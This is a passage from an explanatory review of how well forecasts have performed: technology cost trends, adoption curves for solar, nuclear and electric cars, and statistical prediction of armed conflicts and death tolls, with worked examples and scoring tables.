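Way and colleagues applied the same approach to energy costs, mainly using Wright's law. When they tested it on past data for solar power, wind power and batteries, most later costs fell inside the 95% forecast intervals. Forecasts for electrolyzers, which use electricity to make hydrogen, were less accurate because the cost record was short and erratic.

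Their forecasts start from 2020, so five years of outcomes are now available. They also published parameters for Moore's law, whose forecasts are easier to check because they don't depend on how much anyone builds. The table shows the costs those parameters imply for 2025, in 2020 dollars per megawatt-hour, averaged over a plant's lifetime. The outcomes come from *Renewable power generation costs 2025* (2026), by the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA).

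| | Cost in 2020 | Median forecast for 2025 | Two-thirds range | Outcome in 2025, as reported | Outcome, adjusted for inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | $57 | $31 | $22 to $43 | $44 | about $36 |
| Onshore wind | $41 | $27 | $21 to $35 | $33 | about $27 |

The adjustment assumes that IRENA's figures are in 2025 dollars, and that US prices rose by a little over a fifth between the forecast's dollar year and 2025. If so, the cost of wind matched the median forecast, and solar cost about a sixth more than forecast but was well inside the range. Two technologies over five years are a weak test, especially as interest rates and supply problems affect both.

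Costs may now be falling more slowly. IRENA reports that solar and onshore wind costs have begun to stabilise, and the cost of solar power didn't change between 2024 and 2025, even though 2025 was a record year for new renewable capacity. Under Wright's law, a year of heavy building should have brought a clear fall. But one flat year can't show whether the trend has broken. Solar module prices were also far from their trend in the early 2000s, and the cost of solar power then fell by 15% a year between 2010 and 2020.

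The ranges become very wide further ahead. Assuming the world replaces fossil fuels quickly, Way and colleagues' 95% interval for the cost of solar power in 2050 runs from about $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour.

### Trends against experts and detailed models

Extending a technology's past trend takes almost no effort, so it is the natural baseline for judging forecasts by anyone who claims to know more about the technology. Many experts and modellers have failed to forecast more accurately than this baseline.

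Climate researchers use large models of the energy system to compare policies. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections by nine modelling teams of how quickly the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected declines averaged 2.6% a year and were all below 6%, but the actual rate was 15%. Over ten years, the average projection implies a fall of about 23%, while the actual rate gives a fall of about 80%. A Wright's law forecast published in 2010 came much closer.

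The modelling teams didn't intend their projections as forecasts, but policymakers relied on them. One cause of the error was the "floor cost", a level that modellers assumed the cost could never fall below. One version of a model published in 2014 had a floor of $2,626 per kilowatt, when the world average was already $2,393. Way and colleagues found no evidence for these floors. Modellers had added them partly to stop their models from switching to solar power implausibly fast.

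Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, checked two sets of forecasts for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. One set was the cost ranges that experts had given in earlier years, and the other came from applying Wright's law and Moore's law to data up to the same dates. The trend models' ranges contained the actual cost more often, and their medians were closer to it. The experts tended to be more confident, giving narrower ranges.

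Both groups were too pessimistic about almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is a structural change across the energy sector, caused by widespread policies and by social and market forces. If so, the same unexpected change affected all six technologies, and they don't amount to six separate tests. Laura Diaz Anadon, one of the researchers, notes in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the study covers one period and a set of correlated technologies.

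Experts can also be too optimistic. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. Farmer and Lafond suggest that experts can be wrong because they share the same information, follow one another or have a stake in the answer. Farmer and Lafond would still use expert judgement alongside trends, since an expert may know of a coming change that past costs don't reflect.

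### Whether and when a capability will arrive

A cost trend doesn't show when the first working version of a machine will appear. People mostly ask experts to predict that, and few researchers have gone back to check the predictions.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, extracted 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources published since 1991, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored them from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A forecast was entirely true if, by 2020, someone anywhere in the developed world had built and tested a complete system, put one on sale or used one, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76.

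Studies of past forecasts have had very different results. In a 2013 paper, Fye, Charbonneau, Hay and Mullins checked forecasts that named the year of a technological event. Albright reviewed forecasts made in 1967 about the year 2000. In 2011, Parente and Anderson-Parente revisited 18 scenarios about mental health care from 1981. Forecasters had expected half of them to happen and half not to.

| Study | Years ahead | What counted as correct | Result |
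|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | 1 to 10 | The event happened near the stated year | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 or more | The same | 14% |
| Albright, computers and communications | 33 | Reviewer's judgement | About 80% |
| Albright, all other fields | 33 | Reviewer's judgement | Under about 50% |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 30 | The scenario happened, or didn't, as predicted | 72% (13 of 18) |
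| Kott and Perconti | 20 to 30 | The system existed by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

Most of the gap between 14% and 76% probably comes from the definition of a hit. Fye and colleagues allowed an error of 30% of the lead time in either direction, so a device predicted in 2000 to arrive in 2020 had to arrive between 2014 and 2026. Kott and Perconti would also have counted an arrival in 2010 as a hit. The drop to 14% is more striking because the margin grows with lead time, from a year and a half for a five-year forecast to six years for a twenty-year one. However, the sample includes few of the longest forecasts, because the researchers removed those with lead times over 20 years as outliers.

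Forecasters thus seem much better at predicting what will eventually exist than when, but there is little to compare their high scores with. Nearly all the military forecasts were that something would exist, and nobody checked how many weapons on an equally plausible list would have come to exist. The scientists also made their judgements by 2018, two years early, and had to guess what vague statements meant. For the mental health scenarios, someone tossing a coin would get at least 13 of 18 right about 5% of the time.

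The studies agree on which subjects are easier to forecast. In Kott and Perconti's data, 38 forecasts about sensing, computing and communication scored 0.87 on average, and 43 about weapons, armour and vehicles scored 0.65. Albright's explanation was that computers and communications already had steady trends of rising capability and falling cost in 1967. If that is right, the better forecasters of new capabilities were partly extending trends too.

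Famous futurists provide less evidence that the future can be predicted than their reputations suggest. In 2014, newspapers celebrated predictions the writer Isaac Asimov had made in 1964 about the world 50 years later, but Kott and Perconti know of no study that counted how many came true.

### Do the data include only the winners?

People mostly collect long cost records for products that reached the market, so the evidence for steady trends may come mainly from technologies that succeeded. Farmer and Lafond chose 66 technologies mainly by what data were available, then dropped 13, including crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity, because their full records showed no reliable improvement. A forecaster working halfway through one of those records could not have known what the full record would show.

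Way and colleagues find that most technologies don't get cheaper after adjusting for inflation. Carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide from industrial plants, has been in commercial use for 50 years, and its cost has not fallen. When they fit Wright's law to nuclear power, its cost rises by about 15% each time the total electricity it has generated doubles.

The method estimates each technology's trend from its own past instead of assuming improvement, so a product whose price has been flat gets a flat forecast. Farmer and Lafond also repeated their test 10,000 times, each time with a random half of the technologies, and the errors grew in the same way. The result therefore doesn't depend on a few unusual technologies, but the test gives no evidence about technologies outside the collection.

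A stronger reply is that forecasters can select technologies too, and those who extend a trend only after costs have fallen for many years will avoid most of the products that never improve. Way and colleagues argue that a technology that is improving steadily tends to keep doing so for a long time. The hindcasts support this only in part, because the researchers used the full record, including the years they were forecasting, to decide which technologies counted as improving. A fairer test would choose technologies using only the first ten years of their records and then follow all of them, including any that stalled. Progress among the 53 chosen technologies was already slightly slower than forecast at long lead times, so such a test would probably find larger shortfalls.

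Selection matters most for a technology with no record yet. A laboratory prototype might follow the path of solar modules or that of nuclear power, and the hindcasts don't help predict which. Kott and Perconti's study has a similar gap, because they counted failed forecasts but not important weapons that nobody had forecast.

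## Technology adoption: speed and ceiling

A falling cost makes a technology more attractive, but it doesn't show how many people will buy it or how soon. Adoption usually follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as fewer potential buyers remain. A forecaster has to know when the technology will start to spread, how fast it will spread and what ceiling it will reach. The speed can be estimated fairly well from early data, which contain almost no information about the ceiling.

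### The logistic and Bass models

The economist Zvi Griliches used the logistic curve in 1957 to describe how American farmers took up hybrid corn. The number of users grows in proportion to the existing users and to the share of the ceiling still unfilled:

growth per year = k × users × (1 − users ÷ L)

Here k is the early growth rate and L is the ceiling. While users are few, the bracket is close to 1 and their number grows by a nearly constant percentage. Growth is fastest at half the ceiling and slows from then on. If t₀ is the date of that halfway point, the curve is

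users at time t = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

In this model new users come only from contact with existing ones, so it can't explain the first users. Bass (1969), whose model is now standard in marketing, added buyers who need no example to follow:

new buyers this year = (p + q × N ÷ M) × (M − N)

M is the size of the market and N is the number of people who have already bought the product. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the yearly chance that someone buys without influence from other buyers, perhaps because of an advertisement. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures the influence of people who already own it.

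Typical values are about 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q. With these values, 300,000 households in a market of 10 million buy in the first year. Sales are about a million a year when 3 million households own the product, and have fallen to about 670,000 a year when 8 million own it.

Bass tested the model on eleven durable consumer goods, and it gave good estimates of the size and date of the sales peak. But those tests used historical sales, and a complete sales curve is much easier to fit than a partial one. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn write in *The Bass Model* that a firm can estimate p, q and M from as few as four periods of sales, or borrow them from similar products before launch.

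### The same start with two different ceilings

Suppose 0.5% of households own a new device, and two forecasters fit logistic curves to its first five years. One assumes a ceiling of 30% of households and an early growth rate of 0.52, while the other assumes 90% and 0.50.

| Years from now | Ceiling of 30% | Ceiling of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
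| 4 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 5.6% | 5.7% |
| 8 | 16% | 21% |
| 10 | 23% | 41% |
| 15 | 29% | 82% |
| 20 | 30% | 89% |

In year 5 the curves differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. A survey of 1,000 households has a typical error of about 0.7 points at that level, which is too large to distinguish them. By year 15 one forecast is nearly three times the other.

The ceiling affects growth only through the bracket in the logistic formula, which is close to 1 for both curves in the early years, so early data contain little information about the ceiling. The formula assumes that growth starts slowing, very slightly, from the first user. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that if growth instead continues at full speed until half the market has bought, even perfect early data contain no information about the ceiling.

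Early adopters may also differ from everyone else, so a product's rapid spread among enthusiasts may not show how the majority will respond. Sandberg and colleagues found a similar problem when they simulated an infection in a population where 10% of people had one level of immunity and incubation period and 90% had another. Two simulations with quite different settings produced the same case numbers for 18 days and then diverged sharply.

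### Fitting before and after the halfway point

In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Debecker and Modis (1994) fitted some 35,000 curves to simulated data to measure how much data a forecaster needs. If the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one with 90% confidence. For an estimated ceiling of 60% of households, the true ceiling would be between roughly 48% and 72%, when half of the eventual buyers already own the product.

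That is a best case, because the simulated data did follow a logistic curve. It is also hard to apply, since nobody can tell whether the data cover half of the curve without knowing the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues found that early fits tend to place the halfway point near the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level, so a forecaster who trusts them will repeatedly conclude that adoption is half complete.

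Fitted ceilings are usually too low. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) describes making several fits with different weights on the data and keeping the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, Modis's forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. Modis considers this within the expected error, but a method that can miss by almost a fifth over ten years is of limited use for planning a factory.

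The Bass model has the same weakness. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*, followed twelve innovations as new data came in. The estimated market size rose by about 5% with each 10% rise in the number of adopters. In simulations of conditions typical in marketing, the estimated market could be 20% too small and the imitation coefficient 30% too high, even though the Bass model itself had generated the data. Using more flexible models to fix this made the estimates drift more.

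Information from outside the sales data improves a forecast more than a better curve does. Lilien and colleagues recommend estimating the market's size separately, for example from a survey of buying intentions, and using sales data only to estimate p and q. Without such information, a forecaster can still make useful forecasts for the next few years, when the two curves in the example barely differ.

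### Solar power: too slow

The International Energy Agency (IEA) is an intergovernmental body whose yearly outlook is a standard reference for energy planners. Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland reviewed its outlooks from 1993 to 2022 and summarised the results in a column for pv magazine. The projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but those of solar capacity were far too low.

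The world had 2,953 gigawatts (GW) of solar panels at the end of 2025, according to *Snapshot of photovoltaics* (Jäger-Waldau 2026). The table compares that total with projections by the IEA and the research firm BloombergNEF, some of them interpolated between published years. The last row is a simple extrapolation in which capacity grows by the same factor from the end of 2021 to the end of 2025 as it did from the end of 2017 to the end of 2021, when it rose from 402 GW to 953 GW.

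| Projection for the end of 2025 | Gigawatts | Error |
|---|---|---|
| IEA baseline, 2021 | 1,365 | 54% too low |
| BloombergNEF, 2020 | 1,534 | 48% too low |
| IEA baseline, 2023 | 1,945 | 34% too low |
| "Recent growth continues", from 2021 | 2,259 | 23% too low |

Part of the gap arises because Jäger-Waldau counts what the panels can produce, while the projections are for what can reach the grid, which is often less. In China's latest five-year plan, 308 GW of panels correspond to 220 GW of grid capacity. At that ratio, the world's 2,953 GW would be about 2,100 GW, making the 2021 projection about 35% too low and the 2023 projection 8% too low. The simple rule is still more accurate than the 2021 projection.

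The IEA mainly misjudged how fast solar would grow. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported that in the agency's 2018 baseline, the number of panels installed each year fell steadily until 2035. On an S-curve, yearly installations peak at the halfway point, so this forecast implied that solar was already halfway to its ceiling. Logistic curves fitted to early data make the same mistake, although the IEA uses a detailed model of the energy system. Even its most ambitious scenario from 2022 had yearly installations peaking at 657 GW in 2040. By Jäger-Waldau's count the world installed 697 GW in 2025, though the IEA's own figure is a little over 600 GW.

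The IEA can reply that its baseline was a conditional forecast. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* explains that it assumed a more or less constant policy environment, in which governments would renew their existing policies when these expired. Some of the error therefore came from new policies. But forecasters who did not make this assumption also predicted too little solar. BloombergNEF's 2019 forecast for installations in 2021 was 124 to 157 GW, which it later raised to 160 to 209 GW, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*. Greenpeace's projections were also too low, according to Carbon Brief's *Guest Post*.

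Raising every new IEA forecast to correct for this would be risky. In November 2026 the agency predicted 3,600 GW of new solar between 2026 and 2031, or about 600 GW a year, which is no growth from 2025 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). The industry may be slowing this time. PVTime's *Global PV Additions Set for First Two-Decade Fall in 2026* reports that yearly installations are heading for their first fall in two decades, though a single year's fall can't show whether solar has reached the halfway point to its ceiling.

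### Nuclear power: too high a ceiling

The IEA's scenarios overestimated nuclear power while missing the growth of renewables, according to DW's *Is the IEA underestimating renewables?* (2018). By the end of 2017 the world had 353 GW of nuclear capacity and 402 GW of solar. In *IEA World Energy Outlook*, a review of the outlooks from 2000 to 2020, Teske found that they also overestimated fossil fuels and carbon capture. General caution about new technology can't explain this pattern, since the IEA overestimated carbon capture even though it was far less established than nuclear power.

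Forecasts of nuclear power were probably more wrong about its ceiling than about its speed of adoption. American nuclear plants cost far more than forecasters expected, and higher costs reduce the total number of plants ordered. A technology's ceiling can change because it depends on the technology's price and the price of its rivals. As solar panels became cheaper, the ceiling for solar power rose and the ceiling for nuclear power fell.

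### Electric cars: too early a start

The hardest part of electric car adoption to predict was when it would start. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) estimates the years between a technology's invention and its arrival in each country. It dates the modern electric car to a General Motors prototype of 1973 and finds an average lag of 37 years across 21 countries. The mobile phone and the personal computer, which it also dates to 1973, each took 14 years on average.

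Someone in 1973 who expected all three technologies to spread on the same timetable would have predicted the spread of electric cars 23 years too early. Fitting a curve could not have corrected the error, because there were no sales to fit. The 37-year figure is also rough. The data on electric cars begin in 2010, exactly 37 years after the prototype, so the figure may partly reflect when the record starts.

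### What sets the speed

Economists explain the S-curve in two main ways. People may copy one another, as in the Bass model, or they may differ in how much they would gain, so that each buys when the price falls far enough. If price matters most, a forecaster can use a technology's cost trend to predict its adoption. An extended Bass model raises the adoption rate by a fixed percentage for each 1% cut in price. The effect of price can be strong. Investors spent 11.5% less on solar power in 2025 than in 2024 but installed 15% more capacity.

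Many technologies also need other investments before they are useful. Fink and colleagues give the example of the car, which needed roads, filling stations and repair shops. Businesses may also have to train staff and reorganise their work. Technologies that need less of this investment can spread faster. Many poorer countries built mobile networks without first building a full landline system, and they now use 4G more intensively than rich countries do.

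Regulation can change the speed of adoption suddenly, especially when one country dominates the market. China installed more than half of the world's new solar capacity in 2025. Its new five-year plan implies adding 220 GW of grid capacity a year, well below the 315 GW it added in 2025. But China reached the previous plan's 2030 target in 2024, so an official target is weak evidence of what a country will do.

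Replacement cycles limit how fast a technology can spread, and forecasters can calculate that limit. Suppose every car lasts 15 years, the number of cars stays constant, and the electric share of new sales rises steadily from zero to 100% over ten years. At the end of the ten years, only a third of the cars on the road will be electric, because two-thirds of the fleet has been replaced and on average half of the replacements were electric. The last petrol cars will leave the road in year 25. Forecasts of the fleet are therefore more reliable than forecasts of sales, just as the number of adults can be forecast more reliably than the number of births.

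### Adoption lags across countries

Adoption lags give some evidence of what forecasters can say decades ahead. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after invention. Fink and colleagues extended the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average of 41 years. Lags varied widely around these averages, as these examples from their results show.

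| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag (years) | Middle 80% of countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 19 to 71 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 12 to 66 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 39 to 65 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 11 to 17 |
| Wind power | 1978 | 23 | 13 to 33 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 1 to 9 |

The order in which countries adopt a technology is much more predictable than the dates. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that the countries that lead in one technology tend to lead in others, so a forecaster can say with some confidence which countries will get a new technology first. They also found that the gaps between countries' adoption levels shrink by about 4% a year, which halves a gap in about 17 years.

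But the technology matters more than the country. In Fink and colleagues' data, differences between technologies alone explain 58% of the variation in lags, and differences between countries alone explain 28%. Together they explain 72%. For a new invention, a forecaster knows how the countries behaved in the past but has no record of the more important factor, the technology.

Newer technologies seem to spread faster, with adoption lags about 1.1% shorter for each later year of invention. Some of this trend is probably an artefact of the data, which end in 2023. A technology invented in 2009 can't have a 40-year lag in them, and its average lag leaves out countries that haven't adopted it yet. The three newest technologies in the data are also all mobile phone networks. It would be unsafe to conclude that the next invention will arrive everywhere within a few years.

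A forecaster can also be right that a technology will reach a country but far wrong about how much people there will use it. Poorer countries use the technologies they have adopted about half as intensively as rich countries on average, and cars only about a quarter as intensively. Comin and colleagues found that once they measured the amount of use as well as the number of users, technologies no longer followed a logistic curve.

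### Forecasting from similar technologies

When a product has no sales yet, forecasters have to base its adoption curve on that of something else, which works best when the two are very similar. *The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption* compares landline calls in six countries, from the United States to Burkina Faso, and finds that the curves have roughly the same shape, shifted in time and level. Forecasters can therefore use the leading countries' experience as a guide to the shape of a late starter's curve, but they must still estimate the delay and the depth of use.

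A firm with many similar products can use their combined sales histories to forecast each one. *Spare Part Demand Forecasting In Every Phase* (2025) tested this on 175 car parts, using the unfinished sales histories of other parts to help fit a Bass model to each one. This improved forecasts even before demand had peaked, when a single product's data are least informative. *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion* (Kohli, Lehmann and Pae, 1999) found that consumer goods that took longer to get from development to market also took longer to reach their sales peak. Development time is known at launch, and including it significantly improved early forecasts.

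For a new kind of product, however, the choice of comparison can decide the answer. In the Bass model the time from launch to peak sales is

years to peak = ln(q ÷ p) ÷ (p + q)

*Forecasting the Diffusion of an Innovation Prior to Launch* draws curves for p between 0.005 and 0.03 and q between 0.20 and 0.40. Sales peak after 6 years if both values are at the top of their ranges and after 18 years if both are at the bottom. Two forecasters who choose different but reasonable comparisons could therefore disagree by more than a decade, even if both do the arithmetic correctly.

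Forecasters can partly avoid the risk of picking a misleading example by using every comparable technology. Fink and colleagues' data include ten technologies invented between 1950 and 1983, from organ transplants to the internet, with average lags of 6 to 56 years and a median of 14. A forecaster who used the whole group would have had a wide range that included the electric car's 37 years, while one who used only the personal computer would have made a confident but wrong forecast. Forecasters still have to decide what belongs in the group, but that decision usually matters less than the choice of a single example.

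Even a large group of technologies leaves out most of the failures, as collections of cost records do. Fink and colleagues deliberately chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted. Lilien and colleagues advise forecasters to include a probability of failure, but note that little is known about the sales patterns of innovations that failed.

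## Armed conflict: continuing wars and new ones

Whether a current war will continue is easier to predict than whether a new one will start. Forecasters have months of data on a war already under way, and the fighting usually continues. They have no such record for a country at peace, and one on the brink of war may look much like others that will stay peaceful.

Conflict forecasters can predict fairly well, some months ahead, whether an existing war will continue. Predicting whether a peaceful country will fall into war is much harder. Death tolls are also much harder to predict, because one large war can cause more deaths than all the others combined.

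### Why "same as last month" looks accurate

Researchers often use death counts from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), which collects them mostly from news reports. In *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025), each observation covers one country for one month, and 87% of these country-months have no deaths.

Suppose 26 of 200 countries had fighting last month, about the same share as in the UCDP data. This month the fighting stops in three of them and starts in three countries that were at peace. The table compares three ways of forecasting this month's fighting.

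| Forecast | Countries right (of 200) | New wars foreseen (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| "Same as last month" | 194 (97%) | 0 |
| "No war anywhere" | 174 (87%) | 0 |
| "Same as last month", plus warnings for ten peaceful countries, two of them correct | 188 (94%) | 2 |

A forecast that every country would stay the same as last month was right 97% of the time, because only six countries changed. Its Brier score was 0.03, against 0.113 for giving every country the base rate of 13%, so its skill was 73%. But this method can never predict a new war, because a new war is a change from last month. The forecaster who issued ten warnings made twice as many mistakes, but was the only one useful to a government trying to prevent a war.

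Scoring the 174 peaceful countries separately removes this illusion. Among them, "same as last month" and "no war anywhere" are the same forecast.

### Forecasts from 2011, checked against 2010–2018

In 2011, Håvard Hegre and other researchers at the Peace Research Institute Oslo published estimates of the probability of conflict in every country for every year to 2050. Their statistical model used poverty, education, the make-up of the population, and past conflict in each country and its neighbours. They estimated from historical data the chance that a war would break out, continue or end, and combined these chances with projections of the background factors.

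*Can We Predict Civil War?* (Nygård, Hegre and Landsverk, 2021) compared the forecasts with what happened between 2010 and 2018. The results depend on how high a probability must be to count as a prediction of war.

| Probability that counts as a prediction of war | Wars predicted | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 30% | 0.6% |
| At least 30% | Nearly 70% | 3.5% |

If 150 of every 1,000 country-years have a war, and the false-alarm rate is the share of peaceful country-years wrongly flagged, the 30% threshold would produce about 105 correct warnings and 30 false alarms. Nearly four in five warnings would be right, which is a good record for forecasts up to eight years ahead. But these figures combine new wars with those already under way when the forecasts began, so they are a poor measure of how well the model predicts new ones.

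The forecasts correctly predicted a conflict in Burkina Faso in 2015 and the end of the one in Sri Lanka. They missed the wars in Libya and Syria that followed the Arab Spring uprisings of 2011. The model had no variable for political upheaval. *Can We Predict Armed Conflict?* (Hegre, Nygård and Landsverk, 2021), a fuller evaluation of the same forecasts, found them reasonably accurate overall, but less accurate for low-level conflicts than for major ones. The model also missed some important region-wide shifts.

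It was better at predicting where wars would happen than when. According to *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025), one reason is that risk factors such as poverty change too slowly to indicate when a war will start. A country that is poor and divided this year will probably be poor and divided next year, whether or not a war starts.

Nine years are also too few to judge many of the forecasts. The model put the probability of war in the United States at around 10% for each year since 2010. If the years were independent, a country with that risk would have a 39% chance of nine peaceful years. The chance would be higher if wars tend to last several years. The lack of a war therefore doesn't show that 10% was too high.

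A model that is accurate in one period may not be accurate in the next. In *The Future is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) retested a well-known model of political instability that Goldstone and colleagues had published in 2010. Its predictive power varied greatly over time. It was highest in the years Goldstone and colleagues had used to test it and relatively poor in more recent years. The Arab uprisings explained only part of the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues concluded that the causes of instability change over time.

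### Predicting new wars

Outbreaks of war in peaceful countries are so rare that even a good warning system will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that three of 150 peaceful countries fall into war in a year. A system that flags two of those three and wrongly flags 10% of the countries that stay at peace will issue about 17 warnings, two of them correct. A flagged country would have a 12% chance of war, six times the 2% average.

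Acting on all 17 warnings would be worthwhile if prevention always worked and a war cost more than about eight or nine times as much as preventing one. If a government did prevent a war, though, the warning would count as a false alarm.

Past violence is the most useful information for most conflict forecasts, but it helps little in countries that have been peaceful for decades. Mueller and Rauh (2022), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, looked for other signals in more than four million newspaper articles. One program sorted the articles into topics, and another estimated each country's risk of conflict from those topics and its conflict history. In an earlier version of the work, Mueller and Rauh found that this method gave useful forecasts even for countries that had long been peaceful. Several topics were linked to a lower risk of war, and these mattered more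 in countries without recent violence.

*Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization* (2025), by Chadefaux and Schincariol, compares models that use only recent violence with more complex ones. Across several countries, the simple models matched or beat the complex ones, and adding structural factors often improved forecasts little or made them worse. Chadefaux and Schincariol propose that this is because violence comes in bursts and leads to more violence, while structural conditions change slowly.

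Both results can be right. Most of the violence that a general test measures happens in places with recent violence, where past deaths are the best predictor. So a model based on newspapers could improve forecasts for peaceful countries but hardly change the overall score.

In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction* (2022), Bazzi, Blair and colleagues tested whether very good data would be enough to predict violence. They combined unusually detailed local records of violence in Colombia and Indonesia with hundreds of risk factors. Their models reliably identified places where violence persisted, but were poor at predicting new outbreaks or escalations a year ahead.

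### Two competitions to predict deaths

The Violence Early-Warning System (VIEWS), a research project that publishes monthly conflict forecasts up to three years ahead, has run two competitions. For the first, teams submitted forecasts by September 2020 of how conflict deaths would change between October 2020 and March 2021. Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre (2022) reported in *The Results of a Prediction Competition* that models could predict changes better than a baseline, and that combining all the entries gave a much better forecast than the average entry. But Hegre and colleagues reported that, by common measures of error, a rule that always predicted no change beat most of the models. Even sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks in places that had been peaceful.

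For the second competition, 13 teams predicted monthly deaths from July 2024 to June 2025 in conflicts that involve a government. Their data ended in April 2024, so they were forecasting three to 14 months ahead. They also made hindcasts for each year from 2018 to 2023, using data up to the previous October. Teams could forecast for countries, for squares about 55 km wide in Africa and the Middle East, or both.

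Teams had to give a range of possible death tolls with probabilities because, as Hegre and colleagues point out, two places with the same expected number of deaths can face very different dangers. A place with a 1% chance of 120 deaths and a place with a 60% chance of two deaths both have an expected number of 1.2, but only the first is at risk of a massacre.

The main measure of accuracy was the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to quantities:

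score = sum over every number x of (forecast chance of x deaths or fewer − actual result)²

The actual result is 1 if there were x deaths or fewer, and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 100, the score is 0.1² × 100 = 1 when nobody dies and 0.9² × 100 = 81 when 100 people die. If the forecast is a single number, the score is the absolute difference between that number and the actual number of deaths.

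The organisers calculated how simple rules would have scored on country-level forecasts. One rule, "Last 12 months", treats each of a country's latest 12 monthly death tolls as an equally likely outcome.

| Year | "No deaths anywhere" | "Same as last month" | "Last 12 months" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 24 | 20 | 14 |
| 2019 | 23 | 9 | 9 |
| 2020 | 32 | 24 | 21 |
| 2021 | 87 | 86 | 77 |
| 2022 | 121 | 131 | 124 |
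| 2023 | 54 | 679 | 50 |
| Average | 57 | 158 | 49 |

Forecasting that each country's monthly conflict deaths would stay at the level of the last month of data worked reasonably well until 2023, when the average error was 679 deaths per country per month. Across about 190 countries, that is a total error of roughly 130,000 deaths a month. The likely cause is the war in northern Ethiopia, which was extremely deadly in October 2022, the last month of data, and ended with a peace agreement in November. The method projected October's death toll for every month of 2023.

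The same rule did much better on a second score, which depends only on the probability given to the correct range of deaths, such as none or 26 to 50. It beat the forecast of "no deaths anywhere" every year, averaging 1.14 against 1.59 (lower is better). Knowing which countries had fighting last month therefore helps to predict which will have it later, but can lead to enormous errors in the predicted number of deaths.

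"Last 12 months" was the best rule overall. Its skill, measured against a forecast of no deaths anywhere, was 60% in 2019 but only 13% over the six years. In 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it did slightly worse than that forecast. Some teams entered models with the same weakness. In a 2024 preprint, Hegre and colleagues describe one that uses only each country's past deaths and so can't predict an outbreak.

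Complex models beat the simple rules by small margins. The model that Mittermaier and colleagues entered for the 55 km squares first estimates the chance of any deaths and then the number of deaths. The table compares it with the best of five simple rules in each year.

| Year | Model's score | Best simple rule | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 10% |
| 2019 | 0.101 | 0.107 | 5% |
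| 2020 | 0.118 | 0.123 | 4% |
| 2021 | 0.925 | 0.928 | 0.4% |
| 2022 | 1.127 | 1.131 | 0.3% |
| 2023 | 0.215 | 0.223 | 4% |

The best rule is a demanding benchmark because nobody could have known in advance which rule would perform best. Mittermaier and colleagues also argue that the margins understate the model's value, because about 99% of the squares have no deaths in a given month and almost any forecast gets those right. In simulated data, models with slightly different scores differed considerably in how well they forecast the places with violence.

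The model had the best square-by-square results of any entry in the real forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025. Like other models, it was better at predicting where people would die than when. For one square in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, it gave a more than 99% chance of no deaths in months when many people died.

These results suggest that forecasts have some skill up to about a year ahead, mostly in places with recent violence. *The geometry of conflict* (2026), which tests another model against the VIEWS forecasts, uses six-month periods because 12 months "likely exceeds" the limits of reliable prediction. That limit is a judgement, not a measurement, and it applies to the month-to-month course of violence, which is harder to predict than whether a war will still be going on.

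### Why one war can outweigh the rest

War sizes have a heavy-tailed distribution, so extremely large wars are rare but not rare enough to ignore. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) gives conflict deaths by country from August 2024 to July 2025. Ukraine had 57,166, more than the next four countries together, while 77 countries had at least one death. Someone who predicted every other country perfectly but expected the war in Ukraine to end in August 2024 would have scored very badly.

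Heavy tails also make it hard to learn the typical size of a war from history. Suppose that every war kills at least 1,000 people, and that the chance of its killing more than x people is

chance = √(1,000 ÷ x)

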